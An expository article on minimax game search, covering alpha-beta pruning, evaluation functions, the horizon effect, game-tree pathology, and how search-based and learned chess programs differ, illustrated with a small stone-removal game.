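# Minimax Search, Learned Value Functions and Goal-Directed Game Play

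## Games, models, policies and values

Minimax search is a method for choosing moves in games such as chess and draughts. The program works out from the rules where each of its moves could lead, assumes that the opponent will always make the best reply, and plays the move with the best result under that assumption. Programmers have used the method since the 1950s. The main alternative is to fit a mathematical function to a very large number of positions in advance. The trained function then produces a move for a new position almost at once, with little or no calculation of what might follow. The strongest game programs combine search with a trained function.

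Suppose two chess programs face the same position and play the same strong move. One is Stockfish, which examines a great many possible continuations before choosing a move. The other is a neural network from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), trained to reproduce Stockfish's judgements. This program scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without explicitly stepping through continuations.

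The moves are the same, so the difference lies in how each program arrived at them. It is hard to settle whether this difference shows that one program pursues a goal and the other does not. The argument that it does is that Stockfish is trying to win, because it picked the move for what the move leads to, whereas the network only reacts. Ruoss and colleagues call the ability to plan ahead and reason about consequences "a hallmark of rationality and human intelligence". The question is hard partly because "goal-directed", roughly "occurring because of an expected outcome", is a contested term, and partly because people often use "model", "search" and "planning" interchangeably, though they mean different things.

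### Games and positions

Chess, draughts, Go and Connect Four are all two-player, zero-sum games of perfect information. Zero-sum means one player's gain equals the other's loss. Perfect information means both players can see the full state of the game, which rules out poker. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, add that the players take turns, that the game is finite and that chance plays no part, which rules out backgammon because it uses dice.

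*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) explains that in any game with these restrictions, every position has a single value for each player under best play. The two players' values are equal and opposite, and they depend only on the current position, not on the moves that led to it. Earlier moves do matter in poker, because an opponent's bets are evidence about the hidden cards.

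A *position* (many papers say "state"), usually written s, is everything about the game at one moment that is needed to continue it under the rules. A photograph of a chessboard doesn't show the full position, because it leaves out whose turn it is and whether either king may still castle. Chess programs commonly use a one-line text format called FEN, which records those facts along with the pieces, any pawn open to capture *en passant*, and two counters. FEN is still incomplete, because the rules allow a draw when the same position occurs three times and a FEN string doesn't record earlier positions. Ruoss and colleagues fed their network FEN strings and had to add a workaround for the missing history.

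A *legal move* a takes the game from position s to a new position T(s,a). A *ply* is one move by one player. The term is useful because chess players often count White's move and Black's reply together as one move, while some papers use "move" to mean a ply.

When the game ends, the final position gets an *outcome value* of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. By convention, every value is given from the perspective of the player whose turn it is. A position worth +1 to the player about to move is worth −1 to the opponent, so the sign flips at every ply. This convention allows the same formula to be used for both players.

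The *minimax value* of a position, V\*(s), is its outcome when both sides play perfectly from there on. The minimax calculation finds this value by working backwards from finished games.

### A pile of stones

Chess is too big to write out, so a much smaller game illustrates these ideas better. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile. Whoever takes the last stone wins, so there are no draws. The position is the number of stones left. It doesn't need to include whose turn it is, because both players have the same moves and values are always given from the point of view of the player to move.

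An *explicit model* of a game is a rule that a program can query to learn which moves are legal and what position follows each one. In the stones game, a player may remove one, two or three stones, but never more than the pile holds, and removing *a* stones from a pile of *s* leaves T(*s*, *a*) = *s* − *a*. For a pile of three, T(3,1) = 2, T(3,2) = 1 and T(3,3) = 0. The same rule covers a pile of three million, but it does not specify which move to choose.

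A *policy* is a rule that gives a move for every position. A *value function* gives the expected outcome from each position as a number. For a pile this small, both can be written as tables. Either can be good or bad, and the table below shows the perfect policy and value function.

| Stones left (s) | Policy: remove | V\*(s) | Value of removing 1 | Value of removing 2 | Value of removing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
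| 0 (game over) | – | −1 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | – |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the top row, an empty pile is worth −1 to the player due to move because the opponent has just taken the last stone.

The three right-hand columns hold *action-values*, written Q(s,a), which give the expected outcome after making move a in position s. A *state-value*, written V(s), depends only on the position. Removing one stone from three leaves two, and the opponent takes both, so Q(3,1) = −1. In general, Q(s,a) = −V(T(s,a)), where the minus sign reflects that it is now the opponent's turn.

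A policy may also give probabilities instead of a single move, and the notation for that is π(a|s), the probability of move a in position s. Every policy has a value function of its own. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper that introduced the Go program AlphaGo, define it as the expected outcome when both players choose all their moves by that policy. Let both players pick at random among the legal moves, each equally likely, and start from three stones:

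- removing three wins at once, for +1;
- removing two leaves one stone, which the opponent must take, for −1;
- removing one leaves two, and the opponent is as likely to take both as to leave the last stone behind, so this averages 0.

The mean of those three is 0, so V(3) = 0 under random play. The asterisk marks perfect play, and V\*(3) = +1. Both values are correct because they are for different policies. Plain V also stands for a program's *estimate* of a position's value, which may be wrong.

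A program can choose a move using a policy, action-values or state-values. With a policy, it looks up the move directly. With action-values, it picks the legal move with the highest value. State-values rate positions, not moves, so the program also needs a model to find the position each legal move leads to. It then looks up the values of those positions and picks the move that leads to the worst one for the opponent. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks for all three methods, and their state-value network needs T(s,a) to find the resulting positions.

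### Networks, self-play and ratings

Tables quickly become impractical as games get larger. Boige and colleagues put Connect Four at about 10^12 positions and the connection game Hex, on a seven-by-seven board, at about 10^22. Large games therefore need a function that can produce sensible numbers for positions that were not used to build it. The usual choice is a *neural network*, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes gradually until the outputs are close to the desired ones. In *self-play*, the program produces its own training data by playing both sides of many games. A policy or value function fitted by training is called *learned*. Some papers call it "amortised", because the program does the calculation once, during training, and then uses the result at every move.

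According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, but it can cycle without converging in other games. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. The convergence proof does not guarantee that a particular network will play well after a particular amount of training.

To find out how well a program plays, its developers usually have it play others and compute an *Elo rating*. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If one player stands d points above another, the expected score per game (a win counts one, a draw half) is

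1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A rating gap of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%, and the 230-point gap that Silver and colleagues use as their yardstick corresponds to 79%. Boige and colleagues object that such ratings measure strength only relative to a particular set of opponents. On the website Lichess, for example, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues earned 2895 in fast games against humans and 2299 against other programs. These ratings come from different pools of players, so they should not be read as two levels of skill.

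### Three distinctions

*Planning* means choosing an action by using a model to predict and compare consequences. One way to plan is *search*, which means generating and comparing several continuations before choosing a move. Game programs differ in three separate ways: whether they use a model, whether they search, and whether people wrote their judgements by hand or training produced them. The common division into programs that plan and programs that have learned combines these differences. The table sorts some examples. Deep Blue is the IBM machine that played Garry Kasparov, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program based on the design of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

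| Player | Model used during play? | Search? | Where its judgements come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | yes | yes | mostly hand-written |
| Stockfish 16 | yes | yes | learned |
| Leela Chess Zero, full program | yes | yes | learned |
| Action-value network of Ruoss and colleagues | only to list the legal moves | no | learned |
| The stone-game policy table | no | no | hand-written |

Search needs some kind of model to generate the continuations it compares. A program can have a model without searching, for example if it uses the model only to avoid illegal moves. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) covers both models that are known in advance and models that are learned. MuZero, which *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues) studies experimentally, learns its own. Its model only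 needs to predict rewards, values and moves well enough for the search to work, and isn't trained to reproduce the board.

The same network can play with or without search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network with 191 million parameters, which its developers tested without tree search and then installed in the full Leela program. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another Leela network plays at grandmaster strength from its policy alone. Search still adds a lot of strength. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, an older Leela network scored 2292 when it played straight from its policy and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations per move.

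A program that plays from state-values is a borderline case between playing with and without search. It tries every legal move on the model and compares the results. Ruoss and colleagues count that as playing without search, while Boige and colleagues call it "one-step lookahead". By the definition above, it is a one-ply search, so a program that a paper calls "searchless" can still be searching one ply deep, depending on which sort of network is playing.

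Whether a program's judgements are learned or hand-written is the distinction most often confused with whether it searches. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) divides grandmaster-level chess programs into classical minimax engines, networks combined with search, and networks without it. That is a fair sketch of the history, but the paper also notes that recent versions of Stockfish, its example of a classical engine, evaluate positions with a neural network. Stockfish 16's network learned from the evaluations of an earlier version, which relied on human rules of thumb. A program can therefore combine classical search with learned judgements. A policy can also involve neither learning nor search, as when a person playing the stone game writes "with three stones or fewer, take them all" on a card.

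All three distinctions describe a program as it plays, and a program may be classified differently if its training is also considered. The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* uses "planning" more broadly, for any computation, at any time, that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. It also argues that people have exaggerated the contrast between deliberative planning and reactive decision-making, because planning and learning both estimate values from later events, simulated by a model in planning and drawn from real experience in learning. Hamrick and colleagues distinguish planning at the moment of decision from planning in the background, which improves a policy for later use. The network that matched Stockfish's move relied on work done beforehand. Ruoss and colleagues trained it on 15.3 billion action-values that Stockfish had computed by search, and they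 estimate that computing them would take about 8,864 days on a single processor.

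## How minimax chooses a move

A minimax program scores a position by first scoring the positions that can follow it. If the game is over, the rules determine the score. Otherwise, the position takes the highest score among its successors when it is the player's turn, and the lowest when it is the opponent's. The name comes from this alternation of maximum and minimum.

Giving every value from the point of view of the player to move reduces the two rules to one:

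V\*(s) = max over a of −V\*(T(s,a))

The reply that is best for the opponent is worst for the player, so negating the value of the opponent's best reply gives the same result as taking the minimum. Finished positions keep their outcome values. Programmers call this function "negamax", and *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) quotes it from the computer scientist Donald Knuth.

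The formula defines V\* in terms of V\*, which would be circular if play could go on forever. The stone game must end because the pile shrinks at every ply. In chess, the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move has the same effect. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives the longest possible game as 6,350 moves.

### Five stones

In the stone game, an empty pile is worth −1 to the player due to move, and piles of one, two and three are worth +1. The next two values follow from those:

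- V\*(4) = max(−V\*(3), −V\*(2), −V\*(1)) = max(−1, −1, −1) = −1
- V\*(5) = max(−V\*(4), −V\*(3), −V\*(2)) = max(+1, −1, −1) = +1

The player facing five stones can therefore win, but only by taking exactly one. A game from five stones can play out in thirteen ways, few enough to check by hand.

| First move | Stones left | Complete games | Games the first player wins | Minimax value of the move |
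|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | +1 |
| Remove 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Remove 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The first player wins about half the games in every row, so counting wins hardly distinguishes the moves. But the players choose which of those games is played, and the first move determines who can force a win. If the first player removes one stone, the opponent can take one, two or three of the remaining four, and the first player can then take the rest and win. If the first player removes two, the opponent can take the other three and win.

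Many games reach the same pile size, so a program can store the value of each size once and reuse it instead of playing through every game separately. A game that starts with twenty stones can be played out in 121,415 ways but has only 21 positions, including the empty pile.

The player to move loses exactly when the number of stones is a multiple of four. This includes zero, because a player facing an empty pile has lost. If a player removes *a* stones from a larger multiple of four, the opponent can remove 4 − *a* to leave a multiple of four again, and can repeat this until no stones remain. From any other pile, the player to move wins by removing the remainder after division by four (one, two or three stones), which leaves the opponent a multiple of four.

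With this rule, a program can play the stone game perfectly without searching to the end. Shannon pointed out that some other games have such a formula, including Nim, which uses several piles. Engineers had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly. He thought chess would probably never have such a formula because its rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

### The guarantee and its price

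The minimax value V\*(s) is the result that the player to move can guarantee against any opponent. Suppose a position is worth 0 to that player. At least one move leads to a position worth 0 to the opponent, and no reply from there can leave the player with less than 0. The player can make another such move next turn, and so on until the game ends in a draw or better. The same argument works for a value of +1. The opponent can also play this way, which prevents the player from getting more than V\*(s).

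This argument holds even if the opponent plays badly. Minimax treats the opponent's best reply as the worst case to prepare for, without predicting that the opponent will find it. If the opponent blunders, the position becomes worth more to the player, who keeps the gain by continuing to play minimax.

What minimax doesn't do is look for moves that make a blunder likely. Take a pile of four, where all three moves have a minimax value of −1 and minimax has no reason to prefer any of them. Now suppose that the opponent removes stones at random, with each legal move equally likely, while the player plays perfectly after the first move:

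- Removing one stone leaves three. The opponent takes all three a third of the time, and otherwise leaves one or two for the player to take. The average result is +1/3.
- Removing two leaves two. The opponent takes both half the time, for an average of 0.
- Removing three leaves one stone, which the opponent has to take. The result is −1.

In that example minimax rates the moves equally, but in a game with draws it can pick the worse move. Suppose one move draws against any reply, while another loses to a single hard-to-find reply and wins against all the rest. Minimax always takes the draw. If the opponent finds the winning reply with probability *p*, the risky move is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, which is better than the draw's value of 0 whenever *p* is below one half. To play the risky move for that reason, a program needs an estimate of *p*, and if the estimate is wrong,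 it can lose a game it could have drawn.

Exact values also don't show how hard a win is to carry out. Shannon described a game between two players of unlimited intellect. They would look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw. The smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one for such players, but he noted that for everyone else, being a queen ahead may be an easy win while being only a pawn ahead may be a very difficult one.

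### Dice and hidden information

In backgammon, players roll dice before each move. The value of a position before the roll is the average of its values after each possible roll, weighted by probability. The players' own choices still use maxima and minima, but averaging makes the size of the outcome values matter, not just their order. In chess, counting a win as +100 instead of +1 would not change any minimax choice. In a game with dice, the larger reward could make it worth giving up a safe draw for a chance to win.

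Hidden information requires a bigger change, because players may need to randomise. In paper-scissors-stone, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, and any fixed choice loses to an opponent who anticipates it. A player who picks each option with probability one third secures an average result of 0 against any opponent. A *pure strategy* always makes the same choice in the same situation, while a *mixed strategy* randomises. Minimax in chess never needs a mixed strategy, but poker players generally do, because a player who bets only with strong cards reveals that their cards are strong.

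### Alpha-beta pruning

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, but it is still far too large for a full minimax calculation. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side and 10^120 lines of play in a forty-move game. A machine that examined one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

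*Alpha-beta pruning* reduces the work of minimax by skipping positions once it is clear that they can't affect the decision. It still finds the same value and an equally good move. Suppose a player can choose among moves A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The nine resulting positions, the "leaves" of this small tree, have numerical values, which could be estimates from a program that stops before the end of the game. All nine values are from the first player's point of view, so the opponent prefers low ones.

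| Leaf examined | Value | Lowest value so far for this move | Best result secured by an earlier move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | 4 | 4 | none yet |
| A, second reply | 7 | 4 | none yet |
| A, third reply | 6 | 4 | none yet |
| B, first reply | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C, first reply | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| C, second reply | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C, third reply | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Move A guarantees a score of 4. The first reply to B is worth only 3, so B can't be worth more than 3. Since A is already better, the program skips the other two replies to B. Each reply to C is worth more than 4, so the program has to check all three, and it finds that C is worth 5. It plays C after examining seven of the nine leaves.

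The program never computes B's exact value, because an upper bound is enough to reject the move. *Learning to Play* (2026) states the general rule: examining only some of the moves from a position gives a lower bound on the position's value if the player is to move and an upper bound if the opponent is.

*Alpha* is the best result that the player can already secure, which was 4 when the program reached B. *Beta* is the lowest result to which the opponent can already hold the player. In a deeper tree, the program tracks both numbers and abandons a position as soon as its value can't fall between them. Edwards and Hart (1963) wrote this as a short recursive program in *The α-β Heuristic*, with one line that stops the search of a position early. They noted that without that line, the program is plain minimax.

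Pruning discards information that would help against a weak opponent. If B's two skipped replies were worth 20 each, the player would average more than 14 after B and about 7 after C against an opponent who replied at random. Alpha-beta skips those replies because minimax would choose C whatever they were worth.

The order in which the program tries the moves affects the saving but not the answer. If it starts with C, the first three leaves establish that it can secure 5. It can then reject A and B after examining one reply to each, for a total of five leaves. If it tries the moves in the order B, A, C, it has to examine all nine.

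Five leaves is the fewest a program can check to prove that this position is worth exactly 5. It has to show that the player can get at least 5, by picking one move, C, and checking all three replies. It also has to show that the opponent can prevent anything better, by finding a good enough reply to each of the three moves. Each proof uses three leaves, and both use the leaf worth 5, so the total is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

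*Research Re* (2024) applies this argument to a tree with *b* moves in every position and a depth of *n* plies. The smallest number of leaves that can prove its value is

b^⌊n/2⌋ + b^⌈n/2⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding n/2 down and up. With 35 moves in each position and four plies, a full minimax search examines 35^4 = 1,500,625 leaves. The best case for alpha-beta is 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449, a saving of more than 99.8%. At eight plies the best case is about three million leaves, only twice as many as the full search needs at four. Good ordering therefore lets a program look nearly twice as far ahead for similar effort.

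The standard source for this result is Knuth and Moore's *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* (1975), but the formula is older. Hart and Edwards credited an equivalent one to a colleague named Levin in *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm* (1961), but gave no proof. In their example, a three-ply tree with three moves in each position, the program visited 27 of 40 positions. The 1963 version of their memo has a perfectly ordered four-ply tree, where searching 17 of the 81 leaves is enough, as the formula predicts.

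A program reaches the best case only if it tries the best move first in every position, but it doesn't know the best move until it has searched. Programs therefore guess, for example by trying captures first or by using the results of a shallower search. A bad guess slows the search but doesn't make the answer wrong.

Alpha-beta pruning now looks obvious, but John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers hadn't noticed it, even though it "characterizes human play" (quoted in *Alpha Beta*, ChessProgramming.org). Even perfect pruning wouldn't make chess solvable by exhaustive search, because it would only cut Shannon's 10^120 lines to something like 10^60.

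### From Zermelo to Shannon

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether the value of any chess position could be defined mathematically and objectively, without notions such as a "perfect player". *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) translates his paper into English and finds that most modern descriptions of it are at least partly wrong.

For each position, Zermelo defined the set of continuations with which White wins however Black plays. If this set is empty, White can't force a win, and Zermelo considered the continuations with which White can avoid a loss indefinitely, which he counted as a draw. If there are none of these either, Black can force a win. Every position is therefore a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Zermelo left open which of these the starting position is, and remarked that chess would lose its character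 as a game if the exact answer were known.

According to Schwalbe and Walker, Zermelo did not work backwards from the end of the game, as minimax does, though many authors credit him with it. He set no limit on the length of a game, so some lines of play had no end to work back from. He was more interested in how long a forced win could take, and claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions. A longer win would have to repeat a position, and White could have won sooner by playing the first time what he played the second time.

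The mathematician Dénes König found a gap in this argument in 1927. Zermelo had tacitly assumed that Black would also play the same way at both visits. László Kalmár repaired the proof shortly afterwards, and in his paper he clearly stated the three-way result now called Zermelo's theorem. According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by working backwards appeared in a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

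Zermelo, König and Kalmár studied positions in which one side can force a win. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Strategic Games"), asked how a player should act to get a good result when that result also depends on the other player's actions. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* credits this paper with the first proof of the minimax theorem. According to the theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value *v* such that one player can secure an average of at least *v* and the other can hold that average to *v*, provided that both may randomise their choices by using mixed strategies. The theorem applies to both paper-scissors-stone and chess. In chess, the players don't need to randomise, and *v* is the minimax value of the starting position.

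Shannon turned the theory into a design for a chess program. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2021) credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with an earlier minimax chess program, in 1948, but Shannon's paper goes into far more detail. He set out the calculation as alternating maxima and minima and illustrated it with three moves, each with three replies. Assuming the opponent's best replies, the moves were worth +1, −7 and −6, so the program would choose the first. He stressed that the maxima and minima must follow the order of play, since each player chooses after seeing the previous move.

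Shannon knew that a position's value can sometimes be determined without calculating any variations. If chess allowed players to pass, White could always get at least a draw. White would play a winning first move if there were one and otherwise pass, leaving Black with the mirror image of a position from which White had no way to win. Real chess doesn't allow passing, so the argument doesn't determine the value of its starting position.

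### The parts of a minimax program

Shannon divided his program into routines numbered T0 to T9. Together they contain the four components any minimax program needs: a model of the game, values for the positions where the calculation stops, an assumption about the opponent, and a rule for choosing a move.

| Component | Stone game | Shannon's chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Remove one to three stones and subtract them from the pile | T0 makes a move; T1 to T7 list the legal moves |
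| Outcome values | −1 for the player facing an empty pile | T8 scores a position, using estimates because the search stops early |
| Assumption about the opponent | The opponent makes the reply that is best for them | The minimising steps in T9 |
| Choice rule | Play the move with the highest value | The maximising steps in T9 |

A programmer can change one component without changing the others. If the model lets players remove up to four stones, the losing piles become the multiples of five. If the limit stays at three but taking the last stone loses, the programmer only has to change the value of an empty pile from −1 to +1. The same calculation then gives losing piles of 1, 5, 9 and so on, so a player facing five stones is now losing rather than winning. Whether the outcome values amount to a goal is a separate and disputed question.

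A machine with only T0 to T7 can play legal chess by choosing moves at random instead of by minimax. Shannon played several games against this strategy and usually gave checkmate within four or five moves.

The assumption about the opponent is the hardest part of the one-line formula to see. The minus sign is correct for any zero-sum game, but the V\* it negates is the opponent's value under best play. To plan for an opponent who moves at random, the programmer has to split the formula back into two rules, with a maximum on the player's turns and an average on the opponent's.

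## Searching to a limited depth with estimated values

Even with alpha-beta pruning, a chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it has to stop at positions whose outcome it doesn't know. Shannon proposed searching a few moves ahead, estimating how good each resulting position is, and working backwards from the estimates as if they were the outcomes of finished games. He also considered replacing search with a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, but it would need about 10^43 entries.

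The rule that produces these estimates is an *evaluation function*, written e(s). If V(s, d) is the value of position s with d plies left to search, the minimax formula becomes:

V(s, 0) = e(s)

V(s, d) = max over a of −V(T(s,a), d − 1)

Finished games keep their exact values. The second line adds a counter to the old formula, and alpha-beta pruning still works.

### Scoring a position

Shannon's sample function counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each pawn with certain structural weaknesses and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, a measure of *mobility*. The king counts 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. The score is White's total minus Black's, and a program using the formula above reverses the sign when Black is to move. Shannon called the weights for pawn weaknesses and mobility rough guesses,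 but programmers can now fit such weights to data.

Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, while Black has a king on g8, a knight on c6 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. (Letters label the columns from White's left, and digits number the rows from White's side.) Neither side has a weak pawn.

| | White | Black | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | +5 |
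| Knights | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Pawns | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Legal moves, if it were that side's turn | 20 | 16 | +0.4 |
| Total | | | +2.4 |

A score of 2.4 means that White is ahead by roughly the value of two pawns, but it is less clear what it means about the outcome of the game. Kaindl points out in *Minimaxing* (1988) that there was no satisfactory theory of what such scores mean, and that they include no measure of their reliability.

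A program that searches one ply with this function plays the rook to d8, giving check. Black then has only one legal move, so the mobility term rises and the score climbs to 3.9, higher than after any other move. But that one move is to take the rook with the knight, which lowers the score to −3.3. A two-ply search includes this reply, so the program rejects the check. Shannon warned that his function is meaningful only in quiet, or *quiescent*, positions. In the middle of an exchange of queens, for example, one side is briefly a queen ahead.

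### The horizon effect

One more ply corrected the mistake in that example, but any fixed limit can still cause mistakes. Suppose White has a king on b2, a knight on a8 and pawns on g4 and h5. Black has a king on g7, a rook on c8 and a pawn on a7. The rook attacks the knight, and Black can capture the knight on either square it can move to, so White will lose it. The program searches two plies and, for simplicity, counts only material.

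| Line of play | White's score at the end of it |
|---|---|
| Current position | −1 |
| White makes a quiet move; the rook takes the knight | −4 |
| White plays a pawn to h6, check; the king takes the pawn | −2 |
| White then plays the other pawn to g5, check; the king takes it | −3 |
| White has no more checks; the rook takes the knight | −6 |

The program plays the pawn to h6 because −2 is better than −4. Black has to deal with the check first, which delays the loss of the knight beyond the second ply. On the next turn the program faces the same choice and gives up the other pawn. It ends up losing both pawns and the knight, when it could have lost only the knight.

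The *horizon effect* occurs because a search with a fixed depth limit can't distinguish postponing a loss from preventing it, so it may give something up only to delay the loss. According to Kaindl, the chess programmer Hans Berliner found that the effect seldom changes the move played once the search is deep enough. It still gives programmers a reason to vary the search depth.

The usual remedy is *quiescence search*, which continues past the depth limit but considers only captures. Under the standard rules, which Beal (1999) describes in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, the side to move tries each capture and keeps the score it already has if none improves its position. This fixes the rook example, because even a one-ply search would go on to find the knight's capture on d8. It doesn't save White's pawns in the second example, because after the king takes on h6, White is to move and has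 no captures, so the search stops with the knight still under attack.

Shannon's test for quiet positions would have detected this. It treats a position as unsettled if any piece has more attackers than defenders, and the program keeps searching until the position settles or the line reaches a maximum length, such as ten moves.

Programs also search forcing lines more deeply. A player in check has few legal replies, so following them adds few positions to the search, and many programs don't count a reply to check as a ply. Shannon calculated that examining every line for three moves by each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at a million evaluations per second. He preferred a more selective program, which he called type B, that follows checks, captures and threats a long way and drops pointless moves early. Such a program can also drop a strong move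 that looks bad at first, such as a sacrifice.

Extending some lines leaves less time to search the others. Ken Thompson tried counting captures as half a ply in Belle, the computer chess champion of 1980, so that the program would search lines with many captures more deeply. Kaindl reports that Thompson undid the change after several bad games. Many captures in a search tree only refute bad moves, and the change made Belle spend more time searching those refutations.

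Most programs decide how deep to search by *iterative deepening*. They search one ply, then start again with two, then three, until time runs out. Repeating the shallow searches adds little work. With 30 moves in every position, a full search to six plies reaches 729 million positions at its limit, and the five shallower searches add only about 25 million. *Tree Algorithms for Computer Chess* (2021) gives two advantages of the method: the program always has a move ready, and each round helps it order the moves for alpha-beta pruning in the next.

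### When deeper search makes things worse

In chess, searching deeper helps. Thompson ran a tournament between versions of Belle with the same evaluation function and search depths from three to eight plies. Their ratings rose with depth from 1091 to 2320, about 250 points per ply, and the eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version by 16½ to 3½. But Beal and Nau (1980) separately analysed simple mathematical models of search and found that searching deeper could make a program's judgements worse. Researchers call this *game-tree pathology*.

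To see how it happens, suppose that every position at the search limit is either won or lost for White. The evaluation function gets each one wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. White is about to choose between two of these positions:

- If both are lost, the choice looks won when the function misjudges at least one of them. The probability is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.
- If both are won, the choice looks lost only when the function misjudges both, with probability 0.1² = 0.01.
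- If one is won and the other lost, the choice looks lost when the function misjudges the won position and gets the other right, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

If Black moves first and decides which of two such choices White gets, four positions lie at the search limit. The chance of misjudging the whole tree then depends on how the wins and losses are arranged among them.

| Positions at the limit | True result for White | Probability of misjudging it |
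|---|---|---|
| All four lost | Lost | 0.19² ≈ 0.04 |
| All four won | Won | 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02 |
| Two lost after one Black move; one won and one lost after the other | Lost | 0.19 × 0.91 ≈ 0.17 |
| One won and one lost after each Black move | Won | 1 − 0.91² ≈ 0.17 |

Searching two plies reduces the error from 0.10 to 0.04 or less when all four positions have the same result, but raises it to 0.17 in the two mixed cases.

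Beal's first model had randomly placed wins and losses, so mixed cases were common. While errors are rare, each extra ply multiplies the probability of an error by 1.24 if every position has two moves, and by 2.82 if every position has forty. According to *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004), this probability approaches one half with enough plies, making the search no better than a coin toss.

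*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) showed that this can happen in a playable game devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, then the other does the same horizontally, and so on until one square is left. If it is a 1, the player who moved last wins. A natural evaluation function is the number of 1s still on the board.

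Nau calculated how often a program would choose correctly when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. With fifteen moves left to play, a program that searches one ply chooses correctly 58.8% of the time, and one that searches thirteen plies does so 50.1% of the time. Only a search that reaches the end of the game avoids this loss of accuracy.

### Why real games mostly escape

The most common explanation is that neighbouring positions in real games resemble each other. A chess move changes only a small part of the board, so a player who is a queen ahead is usually still winning after the next move. To test this idea, Nau changed the board setup in Pearl's game. He gave every move in the game tree a random value of +1 or −1, and marked a final square 1 if the values of the moves leading to it had a positive sum. Positions that share most of their history then tend to have similar results.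 In simulations with fourteen moves left, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7% with a one-ply search to 98.1% with a twelve-ply search.

Beal made a similar change to his model by letting a fraction of positions have successors that all share the same result. With sixteen moves per position, search helps once this fraction exceeds about 0.3. He then examined the chess ending of king and pawn against king, where the exact result of every position is known, and estimated the fraction at 0.7 to 0.8. At that level, his model predicts that search helps for any number of moves per position.

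Pearl doubted that resemblance could be the answer for chess. He found it hard to imagine a position so strong that a sufficiently stupid move couldn't spoil it. Kaindl replied that a full-width search spends most of its time on stupid moves, so most positions at its limit are already so lopsided that one more blunder wouldn't reverse the result. His reply is good for full-width search but weaker for a program that discards bad moves early.

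Pearl's preferred explanation was that some lines end early. A checkmate three plies away needs no estimate, and in his model enough of these exact results remove the pathology. Abramson (1985) adds some support in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, where an evaluation function that recognised certain forced wins was not pathological, even though it missed many others. But finished games are rare in actual chess searches. Kaindl cites statistics from the program Merlin in which they usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions, and he notes that search helps even when it reaches none. He thinks "traps" matter in a broader sense that includes forced wins of material, which search finds and a static count misses.

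Deeper search might also help because estimates become more accurate as the game goes on, but they would have to improve very quickly. Nau reports in a later paper that Pearl showed, for one class of games, that the error must fall by more than half with every ply. In Pearl's game, the pathology occurs even though the count of 1s becomes much more accurate near the end. Chess evaluation functions of the time were notoriously poor in the endgame, yet deeper search still helped.

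In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek (2008) gives a version of this idea that doesn't need better estimates. His model uses a continuous scale of values instead of just wins and losses, with random errors of the same typical size at every depth. Near the start of the search, an undecided position has a value close to zero, so a small error can make it look won or lost. Deeper in the search, many positions have values far from zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a position truly worth 0.5 looks lost 31% of the time, but one worth 2 looks lost only 2% of the time. This alone removed the pathology from a model otherwise equivalent to Beal's. The pathology returned when Luštrek allowed only a few distinct values.

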